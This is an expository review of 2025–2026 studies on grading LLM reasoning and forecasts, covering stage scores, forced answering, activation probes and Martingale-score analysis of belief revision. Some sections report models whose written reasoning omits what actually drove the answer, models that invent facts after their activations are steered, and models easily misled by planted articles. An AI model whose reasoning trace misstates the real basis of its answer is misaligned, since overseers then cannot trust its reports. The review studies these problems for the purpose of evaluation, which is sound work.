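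The weakest task was matching the behaviour in an article to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. No model found even a quarter of the techniques the experts had listed. Recognizing a technique requires working out what the attackers were doing, which takes much more inference than copying an address out of the article. Quiz-style tests can miss this weakness. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%.

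The descriptions of attackers were very clear but poorly sourced, and the clarity might well sway a reader who gave the finished report a single overall mark. These scores call for some caution. Those for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o match to within 0.001 on all six dimensions, which would be a remarkable coincidence over 412 articles and may be a reporting error. GPT-4o was also the judge, though Chen and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time after two rounds of adjusting its instructions in response to the experts' feedback.

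Separate scores also show which steps a better system has failed to improve. Chen and colleagues built an agent that checks details against outside databases and uses expert feedback. With GPT-4o, the agent raised the accuracy score for descriptions of attackers from 1.5 to 2.7. But with all four models, the agent found slightly fewer of the attackers' techniques than the model had found alone, which a comparison of only the finished descriptions would not have shown.

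### Grading the approach as well as the answer

A stage score still covers only what the model produced at that stage, not how it got there. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to grading how an agent works. Its 243 tasks have reference answers, so a grader can compare an agent's approach with its result. One task is to work out the most a battery in Texas could cost and still earn a 13% return over fifteen years. An agent has to retrieve the electricity prices, simulate when the battery would charge and discharge, and calculate the return. An agent that invents the prices should lose marks for its approach even if its answer happens to be right.

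Three LLM judges from different companies scored every run, and the median was the final score. They graded the agent's approach from 1 to 5 by comparing its trace with steps suggested by an expert. The prompt for this grade omitted the expected answer and included an instruction to ignore whether the agent's answer was correct, which is a sensible guard against outcome bias. The judges also scored accuracy from 0 to 1 and sources from 1 to 5.

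| Model | Approach | Accuracy | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.94 | 0.56 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.74 | 0.62 | 2.77 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 3.74 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.70 | 0.49 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.69 | 0.57 | 4.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.42 | 0.43 | 2.16 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.39 | 0.38 | 3.11 |

A different model leads each column, though only GPT-5.2's lead on sources is clearly larger than the margins of error. Across the seven models, approach and accuracy scores correlate at about 0.7, but only at about 0.4 on quantitative modelling, the hardest category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the best approach score in that category (4.32, against 3.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but Gemini was more accurate (0.66 against 0.53). Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

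Akinpelu and colleagues see a gap between planning and execution because even the worst approach score, 3.39, is 68% of the maximum, while the best accuracy is 62%. The comparison is unfair because the approach scale starts at 1. A score of 3.39 is about 60% of the way up that scale, so the gap between the two figures disappears. The models may well plan better than they execute, but an evaluator would need to check the plan and its execution separately to show that.

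The source score has a different problem, because the judges assigned it from the final answer without looking at the trace. An agent could consult the right database, fail to mention it and get a low mark. Akinpelu and colleagues asked 61 questions both with and without naming the source to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro's source score fell from 3.88 to 1.84 when the source wasn't named, but its accuracy hardly changed (0.69 with the source named and 0.71 without). Across the models, the mix of tools was almost the same in both versions, apart from some extra web searches. A low source score is a fair criticism of the answer, since a reader can't check it, but it isn't evidence of bad research.

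### Steps, stages and finished products

Only the energy study grades the trace itself, and even there the judges give one mark for the whole approach.

| Standard or study | What the grader reads | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | The finished analysis | The reasoning that the analyst chose to display |
| HypoArena | The submitted hypotheses and their support | A richer final product |
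| CyberThreat-Eval | The output of each task | Intermediate products, but not the inferences behind them |
| Energy analytics | The trace for the approach, the answer for accuracy and sources | The route as a whole, plus the final product |

Grading the steps matters most for errors that don't show in the final product. If a model rejects an important article during triage, the report may still read well. Similarly, if a HypoArena model's answer lacks the right explanation, only its trace would show whether the model dropped that explanation or never generated it. A model with the first problem needs help choosing among hypotheses, while a model with the second needs help generating them.

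Grading the finished report can catch other problems, such as a conclusion that contradicts the evidence two pages earlier. Stage scores can miss this kind of error, especially when each test has its own data, as in CyberThreat-Eval, so that no model has to work with its own earlier mistakes. Stage scores also don't show which mistakes matter. Extra articles from triage may take an analyst an hour to read and leave the report unchanged, while one missed technique could leave a customer exposed. Researchers could test how much a mistake matters by correcting one stage and seeing how much the final report improves, as with errors in a forecaster's trace.

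## Experiments on premature commitment

Correcting a step and rerunning the model can show whether that step mattered. Researchers have run similar experiments to find out whether a model's answer was fixed before it wrote any reasoning. They often call this commitment, but they use the word for at least three different things.

| What researchers call commitment | How they measure it |
|---|---|
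| The model has its answer before any reasoning | Make the model answer at once and compare this with its answer after reasoning, or try to predict the answer from its internal state before it starts |
| The model is confident from the first steps | Cut the trace at several points, ask for an answer at each, and count how often it matches the final one |
| Repeated runs converge early on one reading | Run the same question several times and compare the model's internal states at the same step |

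None of these is enough to show premature commitment. The model must also have settled on an answer before weighing the available evidence, and later evidence must have failed to change that answer. A model may answer at once because the question is easy, and ten runs may agree because they all found the same good source.

### Answering before reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested two forecasting models from Eternis, a company where some of the authors work. Each question calls for a short answer, such as the name of the court where a rapper will first appear on a terrorism charge. The prompt normally includes five news articles, and the model has no search tool. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

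In *forced answering*, the researchers insert an empty reasoning section after the prompt, so the model has to answer immediately. On each of 302 test questions, they ran the larger, 32-billion-parameter model ten times this way and ten times with its usual reasoning. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The model also stated nearly the same confidence either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90. On two sets of questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time.

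The remaining third of the test questions doesn't necessarily show that reasoning had an effect, because these models often give different answers to the same question. When the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model reasoned about the same question ten times, at most 66% of its answers on average matched its most common one, at the least random setting tested. The larger model's immediate answers may therefore match its usual answers about as often as another set of fully reasoned answers would.

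Reasoning rarely rescued a wrong answer. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it on 4% of questions and ended with the same wrong answer on 72%. The right answer was usually missing altogether from the candidates the model had considered likely. To measure how widely the model spread its probability over candidates, the researchers used entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. Entropy is 0 if one candidate has all the probability and 0.69 if two candidates share it equally. The table divides the test questions into thirds.

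| Spread of candidates | Accuracy at once | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group, but the gain is four points in the high group too. The three groups' gains average 3.3 points, too far above the overall gain of 1.9 for rounding to explain, so the group and overall figures probably come from different calculations. The paper's practical finding looks more reliable. The researchers trained a classifier to pick out questions the model could answer immediately, which cut the text the model generated by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

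### An early answer can still use the evidence

These results support the claim that reasoning seldom changes this model's forecasts, but they don't show that the model commits prematurely. The articles were already in the prompt, so the model processed all the evidence it would get before it produced its first word. If one article names the court, the model can answer correctly at once. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles contained the answer, and on about 30% when they didn't.

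The Airbnb forecaster, by contrast, gave its first probability, 0.98, before finding important evidence. It changed its forecast once it found that evidence, so the 0.98 was a hasty estimate rather than a premature commitment.

To test for premature commitment, researchers need to give a model some of the evidence after it has made a forecast. They could supply three of its five articles, ask for a forecast, and then supply the other two. In a second set of runs, they could reverse the order. If the final forecasts depend strongly on which articles came first, the model isn't revising its early answer enough. If they don't, the early answer does little harm, except that it makes the later reasoning look more useful than it was.

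### Removing and planting evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the smaller model's trace reflects the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each version of the prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three runs. The average moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the trace showed no change.

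"No change" has a technical meaning here. The model words its reasoning differently each time, so the researchers needed to know how much two traces differ when nothing has changed in the prompt. They calculated

$$\text{change} = S_{\text{original, original}} - S_{\text{original, removed}},$$

where $S$ is the average similarity of two traces in wording and sequence of characters. Suppose traces from the original prompt have a similarity of 0.40 with one another and 0.41 with traces written without the article. The change is −0.01, and the case counts as unchanged.

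This measure can miss a change confined to one important sentence. It can also count a case as a change when removing an article has no effect on the trace, because random variation will still put the result above zero about half the time.

The shifts in probability may also be partly random. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of $s$ from run to run, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/3}$. With $s = 0.065$, chance alone would produce shifts above 0.05 in about 35% of comparisons, which is the share the researchers found (460 of 1,303). The actual run-to-run variation may be smaller, but the 23% is hard to interpret without knowing it. Running the unchanged prompt in two batches would show how many shifts to expect by chance.

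Planting evidence produced a clearer result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers added it to the prompt. The model adopted and cited the misleading evidence on 81% of the questions, mentioned the article but resisted it on another 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%).

The model therefore seems fairly likely to disclose evidence that is conspicuous and points to a particular answer. But it was also very easy to mislead. A grader who rewards citing evidence would give marks to most of these traces, even though the model had accepted a fabricated article. A grader who also checks sources could catch the mistake, because the trace identifies the article. The 2.5% isn't comparable with the 23% from the removal experiment, because a judge looked for citations in one and a formula compared wording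 in the other.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it works towards the next word. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. In its simplest form, it averages the activations over the text to get a vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and computes

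$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + b.$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that the score predicts a chosen outcome. Sarfati and colleagues used the score to predict whether the model's final answer would be correct.

The best probe was no better than the model's own stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, each method ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time. The probe was better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.044 between predicted and actual accuracy, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Answers that the model stated with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

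The probe's calibration advantage may not require access to the model's internals. The probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model's stated confidence was not corrected against them. Someone could use the same answers to learn that this model is right about 70% of the time when it states 93% confidence. In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers adjusted stated confidence this way for a model trained to be well calibrated, and the adjusted confidence had a smaller calibration gap than the probe (0.125 versus 0.143).

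A probe that used only the prompt separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as one that used the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues take this as further evidence that the forecast is mostly settled in advance. But a probe for correctness could succeed by detecting which questions are hard, even if the model hadn't chosen an answer. Forced answering is better evidence because it produces the answer itself.

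The researchers also used a probe to check the traces in the removal and planting experiments. Changes in the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability, compared with 0.22 for changes in the trace after articles were removed. In the 107 cases where the trace seemed unchanged, the probe's score and the forecast moved in the same direction 79% of the time. "Lie detector", Sarfati and colleagues' name for the probe, is too strong because random differences between runs could move the score and the forecast together, and the probe doesn't identify which article was responsible.

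Probes can also predict the answer itself. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained them on five small models and four kinds of two-choice question, using only the activations just before the reasoning started. Given one question that the model would go on to answer yes and one that it would answer no, the probes usually told them apart more than 90% of the time. They did worst on logical deduction, at 69% to 88%. Reasoning also helped most on those questions, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. If a probe can easily predict the answer in advance, the written reasoning probably adds little, as in the forecasting experiment.

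Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model was reasoning. This often flipped the final answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Some of the resulting traces contained invented facts that supported the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contained true facts but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A careful grader could notice either problem, though someone who didn't know the subject might miss an invented fact.

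When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with three dots, the model usually kept its answer. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on questions about anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time. "Pre-committed" is therefore a misleading name for some of these answers, which were available before the reasoning but easy to overturn.

### Confidence that starts high

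In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked the model for its answer several times at each point. The share of answers at each point that match the final one forms a *confidence trajectory*. A trajectory that climbs from 12% to 99% suggests that the reasoning produced the answer, while one that starts at 95% suggests that the model had the answer before it began reasoning.

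The researchers labelled a trace prematurely confident if the rank correlation between confidence and position in the trace was below 0.4. A second language model, o3-mini, then split each trace into statements and looked for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace.

| Benchmark | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
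|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (legal admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Prematurely confident traces were more likely to contain a flaw even when the final answer was correct. Among correct answers on CSQA, 10.0% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 4.8% of the others. On GPQA, the figures were 71% and 57%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, and the confidence trajectory gives some indication of which correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

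The evidence is weakest on MuSR, which most resembles analytic work because the model has to combine clues from a long text. The difference there is only 0.09 flaws per trace, and it reverses at some other cutoffs the researchers tried. They also report that 67% of correct answers on MuSR had a flawed trace, as did 81% of incorrect ones. But in the main comparison, the share of flawed traces was 66% in one group and 63% in the other. These figures can't all describe the same set of traces, because the first pair puts the overall rate between 67% and 81%, while the second puts it between 63% and 66%.

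A rank correlation also ignores how high the confidence is. A trajectory that rises steadily from 90% to 100% has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradual, although the model was almost certain from the start. One that fluctuates around 30% before jumping at the end can count as premature. Some of the flawed traces in the premature group may therefore come from hard questions on which the model never had a settled answer.

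The flaw labels are also open to some doubt. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which idea a man called James might not like. The model writes that he would probably favour "control model" and answers "manual". The researchers call this a contradiction, but if James would favour "control model", the model had a reason not to choose it as the answer. Other examples are convincing, such as one in which a model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, reasoned that murder leads to jail, and then answered "go to jail".

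### Training a model to settle later

Gai and colleagues also turned the trajectory into a training signal. Their method starts with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that score well. At six points in each attempt, they measure the share $c_k$ of trial answers that are correct. They then subtract

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6)$$

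from the attempt's usual score, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the trial answers are correct throughout, the terms cancel and $P$ is 0. If the share correct rises evenly from 0 to 1, $P$ is $-0.7\eta$, and subtracting it raises the score. In practice, the method gives a bonus for gradual progress more than a penalty for early confidence.

The largest gain came on a hard arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 19% with ordinary training to 61%, and the share of traces with flaws fell from 94% to 46%. The paper's appendix gives the ordinary accuracy as about 30%, which would make the gain smaller. Accuracy rose by only two points on an easier version of the puzzle. It rose by three to six points on science questions, depending on model size.

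Some of the gain on the hard puzzle came from rewarding failed attempts that had passed through a correct answer. When the researchers applied the adjustment only to successful attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points, a little over half of the full improvement. The better-trained model was also slightly more likely to acknowledge misleading hints. On one set of mathematics problems, it did so in 22% of traces, up from 15%.

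The remedy doesn't require anyone to label individual steps, but it does require the correct answer. For forecasting, that means waiting for the outcome, so the bonus would depend on luck as well as reasoning. A model that raised its forecast from 0.3 to 0.9 because of a rumour would get the bonus if the event happened. The results also come from puzzles, mathematics and science questions where the prompt contained everything the model needed, so it is unclear whether the method would help an agent that has to find its own evidence.

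### A token limit that changed the result

Unlike Gai and colleagues, who cut traces short on purpose, Jo (2026) did so by accident in *Committed Before Reasoning* and nearly drew the wrong conclusion. The study used one question, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo was testing whether Qwen3-8B, an open model, made the same mistake as an earlier version of Claude, which had recommended walking and then justified it.

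In the first full test, the model could generate at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) per run. With reasoning turned on, it made the mistake of recommending walking in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the system prompt, compared with 85% to 100% without reasoning. This difference may overstate how much reasoning helped, because runs with no recommendation were counted as runs without the mistake. There were 35 such runs with reasoning, and in 31 of them the model had run out of tokens before reaching an answer.

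With a limit of 4,096 tokens, every run finished, and the range with reasoning was also 85% to 100%. Reasoning may still help slightly, since the averages over the five system prompts were 89% with it and 95% without. One question and one small model can't show how common the mistake is, but anyone comparing models with and without reasoning should count unfinished traces separately.

Jo also examined 22 runs with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of the runs (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. Those 15 included five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, so an early leaning towards one answer didn't always last. The oracle's accuracy also depended on how Jo phrased the question. Even when the text it examined already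 contained the recommendation, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question, but in 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

### Agents that search

A search agent is a better subject for studying premature commitment, because its first conclusions can influence what it looks for next. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested whether similar internal states early in an agent's work go with similar behaviour over the whole run. Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions ten times each, using tools to search for and retrieve documents. At the fourth step, the researchers took the model's activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ from each of the $n$ runs and averaged their similarity over all pairs:

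$$\text{Sim} = \binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\mathbf{h}_j).$$

Variation between runs was measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by its average. Greater similarity was associated with less variation (correlation −0.35). The association was at least as strong in two other models and on a second set of questions.

Overlap in the retrieved documents is a simpler explanation for much of this. Runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar activations and probably take similar numbers of steps. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted variation better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After the researchers controlled for that overlap, no significant association between activations and variation remained. On the harder half of the questions, activations and variation were essentially uncorrelated even without that control (−0.02).

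Convergence also did not indicate whether the agent was right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions it usually got right and 0.93 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be chance. Mehta and Datta therefore call their measure a sign of stability and do not call the convergence premature. The measure may still help to decide which questions need more runs.

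They also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy after its third step. Its runs varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length. But the neutral text itself seems to have made the runs more variable. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was only 15% and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy didn't improve. Telling an agent to commit can make it more consistent without giving it a better reason for its answer.

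Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, tried to prevent early commitments and undo them. DeepRewind is an extra layer of software on an existing research agent. It keeps a graph of the agent's sources, evidence, claims and plans, with links showing what supports, contradicts or depends on what. Before the agent accepts a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. The software then calculates

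$$\text{risk} = \frac{\kappa + \lambda + \gamma}{3}\,(1 - TC).$$

Here $\kappa$ is how far the claim would narrow the competing explanations, $\lambda$ is the share of the evidence against it, and $\gamma$ is how much later work the agent would have to redo if the claim proved wrong. $TC$ is the estimated chance that planned research would expose a contradiction. The software blocks the claim if the risk exceeds 0.35.

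Suppose an agent investigating the payment failure tries to conclude that the update caused it, with $\kappa = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.7$. If it has few further checks planned and $TC$ is 0.3, the risk is $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, and the software blocks the conclusion. If it plans to examine the servers that never received the update and $TC$ rises to 0.6, the risk falls to 0.24 and the software allows the conclusion. If strong contrary evidence turns up later, the software withdraws the claim and marks the work that depended on it as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support.

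Abaskohi and colleagues count a commitment as premature if later evidence in the same run overturns it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of premature commitments fell from 31.7% to 13.1% under ordinary conditions, and from 46.4% to 20.2% when the agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses. The reported overall reduction of 59.1% matches the average over three starting conditions, all with GPT-4o. Nearly all of the improvement came from blocking, which alone lowered the share to 14.5%. Withdrawing claims afterwards without blocking left it at 31.2%.

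This is closer to premature commitment than an immediate answer is, because new evidence arrives after the agent has settled. But the measure depends on the agent finding that evidence. An agent that accepts its first explanation and never looks for evidence against it would have no overturned commitments and score a perfect 0%. The measure can also count a reasonable conclusion as premature if surprising evidence appears later. And the software uses its own graph of the evidence both to block claims and to determine which ones were overturned, with no human labels to check the results against.

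The finished reports provide a more independent test. With DeepRewind, the share of reference findings in them rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models and two benchmarks. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, it rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, so most of the findings were still missing. DeepRewind also made the agent harder to mislead. When the researchers planted evidence for a claim at the start, the agent avoided adopting the claim without independent support in 72% of runs, up from 44%.

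### Grading with only the written trace

A grader who sees only the trace can judge whether its argument is sound. The grader can see if a conclusion contradicts the preceding paragraph, or if the agent relies on a dubious article that it cites. But a criterion such as whether the agent changed its probability in proportion to what it learned depends partly on what caused the change. The experiments with forced answers and missing articles give good reason not to rely on the trace to identify that cause.

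Graders shouldn't deduct marks just because an answer appears early, since all the evidence may have been in the prompt. With a search agent, a better warning sign is a confident early claim followed by searches only for evidence that supports it. When the agent states several probabilities, graders can also use the Martingale Score, which tests whether early beliefs predict the direction of later changes.

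An evaluator who can rerun the model can get some of the missing information with little effort, even without access to its activations. On a sample of questions, the evaluator can force answers, remove articles and add contrary evidence late. Each version needs several runs, as does the original, for comparison. If the forecast stays the same without the supposedly decisive article, the paragraph about that article may still be a good explanation for the reader, but the evaluator should not credit it as the reason for the forecast.

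## Measuring how forecasts are revised

An evaluator who can't rerun a model can still study how its forecasts changed, provided it gave a probability for the same question more than once. Whether a single revision was justified depends on the evidence behind it, but some patterns of revision across many questions point to a fault regardless of the evidence. An evaluator can find these patterns without reading the reasoning or waiting for outcomes.

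### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Suppose a forecaster gives a merger a 60% chance of going through, and a regulator will publish a report tomorrow. The forecaster thinks the report is equally likely to be favourable, which would raise the forecast to 80%, or unfavourable, which would lower it to 40%. The average of tomorrow's possible forecasts is 60%, the same as today's. If it were 70%, the forecaster would already have a reason to say 70%. In general, for an event $A$ and possible pieces of evidence $e$,

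$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(A\mid e) = P(A).$$

A sequence of beliefs with this property is a *martingale*. Only the average change has to be zero. Someone who gives a company a 90% chance of surviving the year will probably raise the forecast slightly as quiet weeks go by, but a small chance of a large fall balances those likely small rises. The property can hold even without outside news. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines it for a model that sees only its own earlier answers, where it means that the model's belief shouldn't drift systematically.

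He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test. They take a set of questions, record an earlier belief $b_{\text{prior}}$ and a later one for each, and fit a straight line to the changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon.$$

The score is the estimated slope,

$$M = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is how far the prior on question $i$ lies from the average prior, and $y_i$ is how far the change on that question lies from the average change.

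For a rational forecaster the expected change is zero at every value of the prior, so the prior and the change have zero covariance and the true slope is zero.

| Question | Prior | Later belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average prior here is 0.5 and the average change is 0. The numerator is $0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07$, the denominator is $0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20$, and the slope is 0.35. Every belief moved further in the direction it already leaned, a pattern He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. This could happen by chance with four questions, but over hundreds it would mean the forecaster tends to find support for whatever they thought first.

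### Scores for six models

He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models on three tasks. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The three prompts gave no special instruction, encouraged critical thinking, or told the model to argue only for its existing belief. The table averages the scores over the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

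| Task | Step by step | Positive scores | Debate | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.037 | 18 of 18 | −0.010 | 6 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | +0.102 | 18 of 18 | +0.072 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | +0.057 | 15 of 18 | +0.143 | 18 of 18 |

These slopes are for a single reasoning step, so the shifts can add up over a chain of reasoning. If beliefs moved away from 0.5 with a slope of 0.037 at every step, a forecast of 0.60 would reach about 0.64 after ten steps.

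In forecasting, the prompts had the expected effect. The average score was 0.018 with the critical prompt, 0.031 with no instruction and 0.062 with the one-sided prompt. In paper review, the one-sided prompt produced the only three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning, even though it was meant to cause entrenchment. The paper gives the average for paper review as 0.086, which matches the average of the scores with their minus signs removed. He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results support this, but the average for paper review was more than twice as high with debate.

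They compared the score's absolute size with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, across combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. Combinations with larger slopes forecast less accurately. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the chance level of 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one slightly worse. They found no such link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to be a good standard for accuracy.

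In forecasting, the link between entrenchment and lower accuracy is a correlation across set-ups, though the paper describes it as causal. A prompt that demands one-sided arguments could make forecasts both more entrenched and less accurate, although the link remained when the researchers controlled for the prompt. The models tested also forecast little better than a coin flip, so the link may differ for more accurate agents, such as those with Brier scores near 0.12.

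### What can mislead the score

A forecaster who never changes a forecast gets a perfect Martingale Score, because every $\Delta b$ is zero and so the slope is zero. The score therefore doesn't detect the most obvious form of premature commitment, including cases where a model's answer is fixed before it reasons. It also doesn't detect revisions that are consistently too small or too large. If a forecaster always moves half as far as new evidence justifies, or one and a half times as far (0.10 or 0.30 instead of 0.20, for example), the changes still average zero at each prior.

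A nonzero slope can come from faulty first forecasts rather than faulty revisions. If the example is reversed, so that beliefs of 0.10, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.90 become 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the slope is −0.26, which looks like overreaction. But if such events really happen 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, the forecaster started out overconfident and then corrected the mistake. The Airbnb agent's fall from 0.98 to 0.45 is a correction of this kind. The original example is similarly ambiguous, because a forecaster who first hedges towards 0.5 and then follows the evidence will also have a positive slope. An agent that is overconfident at first and entrenched afterwards could have a slope close to zero despite both faults.

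Outcomes can distinguish these cases because they show whether the earlier or the later beliefs were better calibrated. Without outcomes, a nonzero slope shows only that the two sets of beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

Random error in the recorded beliefs lowers the slope. If a prior is recorded too high, the next change will look too low by the same amount. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses the Martingale Score on agents that choose experiments, notes that consecutive changes share an error with opposite signs. When true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error has one of 0.05, a rational forecaster's measured slope is about −0.06.

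The way He and colleagues recorded beliefs could push the slope up. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimate the model's belief after each step, rather than asking the model for probabilities. GPT-4o's estimates correlated between 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two human raters, but this measures agreement about levels, while the score depends on small changes. GPT-4o's prompt also contains all the steps in one list, so it can see how the reasoning ends while it estimates the starting belief. If this moved each estimate a tenth of the way towards the next one, a perfectly rational reasoner would get a slope of about +0.02, assuming the same spread of priors and typical changes of 0.1 per step. The average slope for forecasting was only 0.037. Showing GPT-4o one step at a time would keep later steps from influencing earlier estimates.

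The biochemistry study adds a second test, from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. For yes-or-no events, a rational forecaster's beliefs $b_0, \dots, b_T$ satisfy

$$E\Big[\sum_t (b_{t+1}-b_t)^2\Big] = E\big[b_0(1-b_0) - b_T(1-b_T)\big].$$

Average movement greater than the average drop in uncertainty suggests overreaction, and less suggests entrenchment. In the four-question example, the average movement is 0.006 and the average drop in uncertainty is 0.041, so the forecaster became much more certain than such small changes could justify. This test can catch an agent whose forecasts swing back and forth, which the slope can miss if the swings are unrelated to the prior. But an agent that never changes its forecast also passes, because both quantities are zero.

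### Comparing revisions with a human crowd's

To tell whether a revision is too small, an evaluator needs some idea of how large it should have been. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) uses the average forecast on Metaculus as the standard instead of the outcome, because scoring against the outcome can reward a model for revising further than the news justifies.

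The researchers paired 203 questions with news items, producing 1,613 pairs. They treated each new comment by a Metaculus user as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the headline that best matched the comment. For each pair, a model then forecast the question in two separate runs, answering on a scale from 1 to 10. The first forecast was as of the day the question opened, and the second was as of the date of the news, with the headline included. The researchers compared the change between the model's two forecasts with the change in the human forecast over the same period.

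The study tested three small open models and versions of them trained to reason. The table shows how often a model's forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's, counting "still" as a direction alongside "up" and "down".

| Model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 24% | 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26% | 35% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22% | 34% |

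Picking one of the three directions at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so even the best results are close to guessing. The models' changes also differed from the crowd's in size, with a typical gap of about 0.15 (root mean squared difference), and their forecasts ended up further from the crowd's after the news than before. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models revise inconsistently and, on the whole, too cautiously.

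When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time instead of 34%. It may therefore be better at interpreting the news than its numerical forecasts reflect. However, the two larger models tended to answer "still" (no change), which would raise agreement if the crowd's forecast often didn't change. Those two models agreed with the crowd less when given all the headlines since the question opened instead of just the latest.

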